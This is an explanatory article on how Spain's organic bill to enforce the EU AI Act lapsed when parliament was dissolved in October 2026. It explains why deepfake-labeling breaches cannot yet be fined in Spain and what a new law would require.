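| Date | Step | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2025 | The cabinet approved the preliminary draft | None outside the government |
| 18 to 26 March 2025 | The ministry took public comments | None; the ministry could still revise the text |
| 26 May 2026 | The cabinet approved a revised text as a bill for an organic law | The government could send the bill to Congress |
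| 8 June 2026 | The bureau that runs Congress assigned the bill to the economy committee | The parliamentary procedure began |
| 12 June 2026 | Parliament's bulletin published the bill | Members had an official text to amend |
| 30 June 2026 | The first deadline for amendments expired | None; the bill remained a proposal |
| 6 October 2026 | The decree dissolving parliament took effect | The bill lapsed |

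The text published on 12 June was a bill, though it is easy to mistake for a law. It appeared in the *Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales*, which prints parliamentary business, including proposals that never pass. New laws appear in the *Boletín Oficial del Estado*, the state gazette. To become law, the bill still needed a vote in Congress, passage through the Senate and the king's signature.

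The government promised an urgent timetable in 2025, and the consultation lasted only nine days, but the cabinet then took fourteen months to approve the bill. When the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública announced the approval, the EU labeling duty was less than ten weeks away. Parliament would have had to pass the bill exceptionally quickly for Spain to have its fines ready by then.

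The change to an organic law also made the bill harder to pass. Spain uses organic laws for certain subjects, including the development of fundamental rights, and Congress must approve them by an absolute majority, or 176 of its 350 members. An ordinary law needs only more votes for than against. The government could not count on 176 votes. *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (González Senosiain, 2026) recounts that three days before the government called the election, Congress rejected two decrees on rented housing with the votes of the PP, the far-right party Vox and the Catalan party Junts. The AI bill might have failed even if parliament had served its full term.

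### The reports that parliament had approved it

Only the cabinet had approved the text in March 2025. Congress received the bill more than a year later and never sent it to the Senate. The Olive Press and IPTC were therefore both wrong to report in 2025 that one house of parliament had passed it.

IPTC's version, in which the Senate had voted and Congress would vote next, also reverses the usual order. Under the Spanish constitution, the government submits its bills to Congress, and they then go to the Senate. Reuters accurately reported that the lower house still had to approve the bill, and IPTC may have inferred from this that the upper house had already done so. The Olive Press may have confused the Council of Ministers, Spain's cabinet, with Congress. Both mistakes made the fines seem much closer to taking effect than they were.

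### How the bill lapsed

In a dossier prepared for members in August 2026, the documentation service of the Congreso de los Diputados still described the bill as assigned to the economy committee. On 5 October, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called a general election for 29 November. The cabinet approved the decree dissolving parliament that morning, and it took effect when it was published the next day.

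Dissolving Spain's parliament ends almost all pending legislation. Civio, a foundation that monitors Spanish public institutions, reports in *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) that Congress had 89 government bills and 220 other legislative proposals pending at the time. Most had stalled in committee or in amendment periods lasting months or years. Parliament can take up a lapsed text again only if someone resubmits it and the procedure restarts.

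The AI bill did not survive the dissolution, because government bills do not. El Plural's *La herencia recibida del 29-N* (2026) counted fourteen initiatives that did: two reforms of regional statutes, five proposals from regional parliaments and seven from citizens. *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (Caballero, 2026), written for the public broadcaster RTVE, listed AI regulation among the measures that would not pass because of the early election. González Senosiain likewise wrote that the AI governance bill expired because of the dissolution.

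Sánchez still supported regulation when his decision to hold an early election ended the bill. Four days earlier, on 1 October, he had rejected self-regulation by technology companies, comparing it to putting a fox in charge of a henhouse, and had called for legal obligations and government supervision. The bill would have provided much of that supervision.

### Why the duty can apply without a fine

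An EU regulation can impose a duty directly on a Spanish company, but a Spanish authority needs a basis in Spanish law to punish a breach. Article 25.1 of the constitution forbids punishment for conduct that was not an offense under the legislation in force at the time, and it covers administrative fines as well as criminal penalties. Law 40/2015, which governs Spanish public authorities, allows them to impose fines only if a rule with the rank of a statute gives them that power. It also requires a statute to define the infringement.

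The AI Act does not fill this gap, because it leaves the penalties to member states. Each state must also establish the procedure for imposing fines, according to the dossier from the Congreso de los Diputados. The Spanish bill was supposed to do both. In the preamble published by the Congreso, the government wrote that the law would designate the supervisors and give them the power to fine. AESIA would have supervised most AI systems, the data protection agency (AEPD) biometric identification and border control, and the governing council of the judiciary AI used in the courts.

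The El Plural article *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) contradicts this account. Published three weeks before the dissolution, it reported that AESIA had held full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. The date evidently comes from the AI Act, whose chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025. But that chapter required Spain to create penalties and did not create them itself. If AESIA had already held the power, the government would hardly have needed a bill to confer it. The claim could not have been right about missing labels in any case, because the labeling duty did not apply until a year after that date.

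AESIA could make a better argument that it can already impose fines. An EU regulation ranks above Spanish statutes, and Article 99(4) of the AI Act lists breaches of Article 50 and sets a maximum fine for them. On this argument, the regulation itself defines the offense and the penalty, and general Spanish law supplies the procedure. But Article 99 is addressed to the member states, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the power to fine directly to each national supervisor. Even with that direct power, Spain adopted an emergency decree in July 2018, two months after the GDPR began to apply, to update its penalty rules, and passed a full data-protection statute that December. A Spanish court would probably expect at least as much legislation for the AI Act.

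### What AESIA and other authorities can do now

AESIA can explain the rules and encourage companies to follow them, and it has published guidance for companies and citizens. It can tell an advertiser that a video needs a label, but it cannot fine the advertiser for leaving it off. The government set out AESIA's organization in Royal Decree 729/2023, in August 2023, long before the labeling duty applied, but a royal decree ranks below a statute and cannot create offenses. It is also doubtful whether AESIA could formally order the advertiser to add a label, because the bill that would have designated it as the supervising authority lapsed.

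AESIA is very unlikely to have fined anyone for a missing label, because the duty to label did not apply before August 2026 and Spanish law has not made breaching it an offense since then. A company fined anyway would have strong grounds to challenge the fine in court.

The AEPD can still fine people and companies for deepfakes that misuse personal data. Its power to do so comes from data-protection law, so the loss of the AI bill doesn't affect it.

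The loss of the Spanish bill also does not affect the AI Office's power to fine the operators it supervises directly, since the bill expressly excluded those cases. Some of the largest AI companies could therefore face an EU fine over marking or labeling even though a Spanish advertising agency faces none in Spain.

A Spanish company that works in several countries may also have to deal with foreign authorities. Germany adopted a law on 28 July 2026 that designates its supervisors and sets penalties, according to the dossier from the Congreso de los Diputados. Other countries were further behind that summer. Ireland had named its authorities in July 2025, but the bill that would set its penalties reached parliament only in June 2026. France was still debating its provisions, and the Italian government had approved only a draft decree on the powers of its authorities. Spain is therefore not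 the only country where the labeling duty applies before penalties are in place, although the dissolution may make this gap last longer there than elsewhere.

Even without fines, companies have reasons to label. The duty is binding, and a competitor could try to rely on a breach in an unfair competition lawsuit. A company that leaves deepfakes unlabeled also cannot be sure that the current absence of fines will last.

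### What a new law would require

Spain still has to set penalties, whoever governs, and it is more than a year late. If the delay continues, the European Commission could take it to the EU's Court of Justice. A new parliament will now choose the text. Europa Press' *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox* (2026) reported on election night that, with almost 90% of the vote counted, the PP had 133 seats and an absolute majority together with Vox, which would be enough to pass an organic law. The party whose AI videos made the subject topical in March 2025 may help set the fine for parties that leave such videos unlabeled.

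A caretaker government cannot submit bills to parliament, so a new government bill has to wait until Congress has elected a prime minister. The next government could reuse the lapsed text or write a different one, with other fines within the EU limits. It could also issue a decree-law, an emergency measure with the rank of a statute, as the government did for data protection in 2018. A decree-law takes effect at once, but Congress must confirm it within thirty days. It cannot regulate matters reserved for organic laws, so it might have to leave out parts of the bill.

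Any new penalties would apply only to breaches committed after the law took effect. If a company published an unlabeled deepfake and withdrew it in autumn 2026, Spain could not fine the company for the missing label, even if parliament later passed the old text unchanged. A deepfake that stayed online would be a harder case. Because each new viewer must be shown the label, an authority could argue that the company committed a new breach whenever someone saw the video for the first time after the law took effect.
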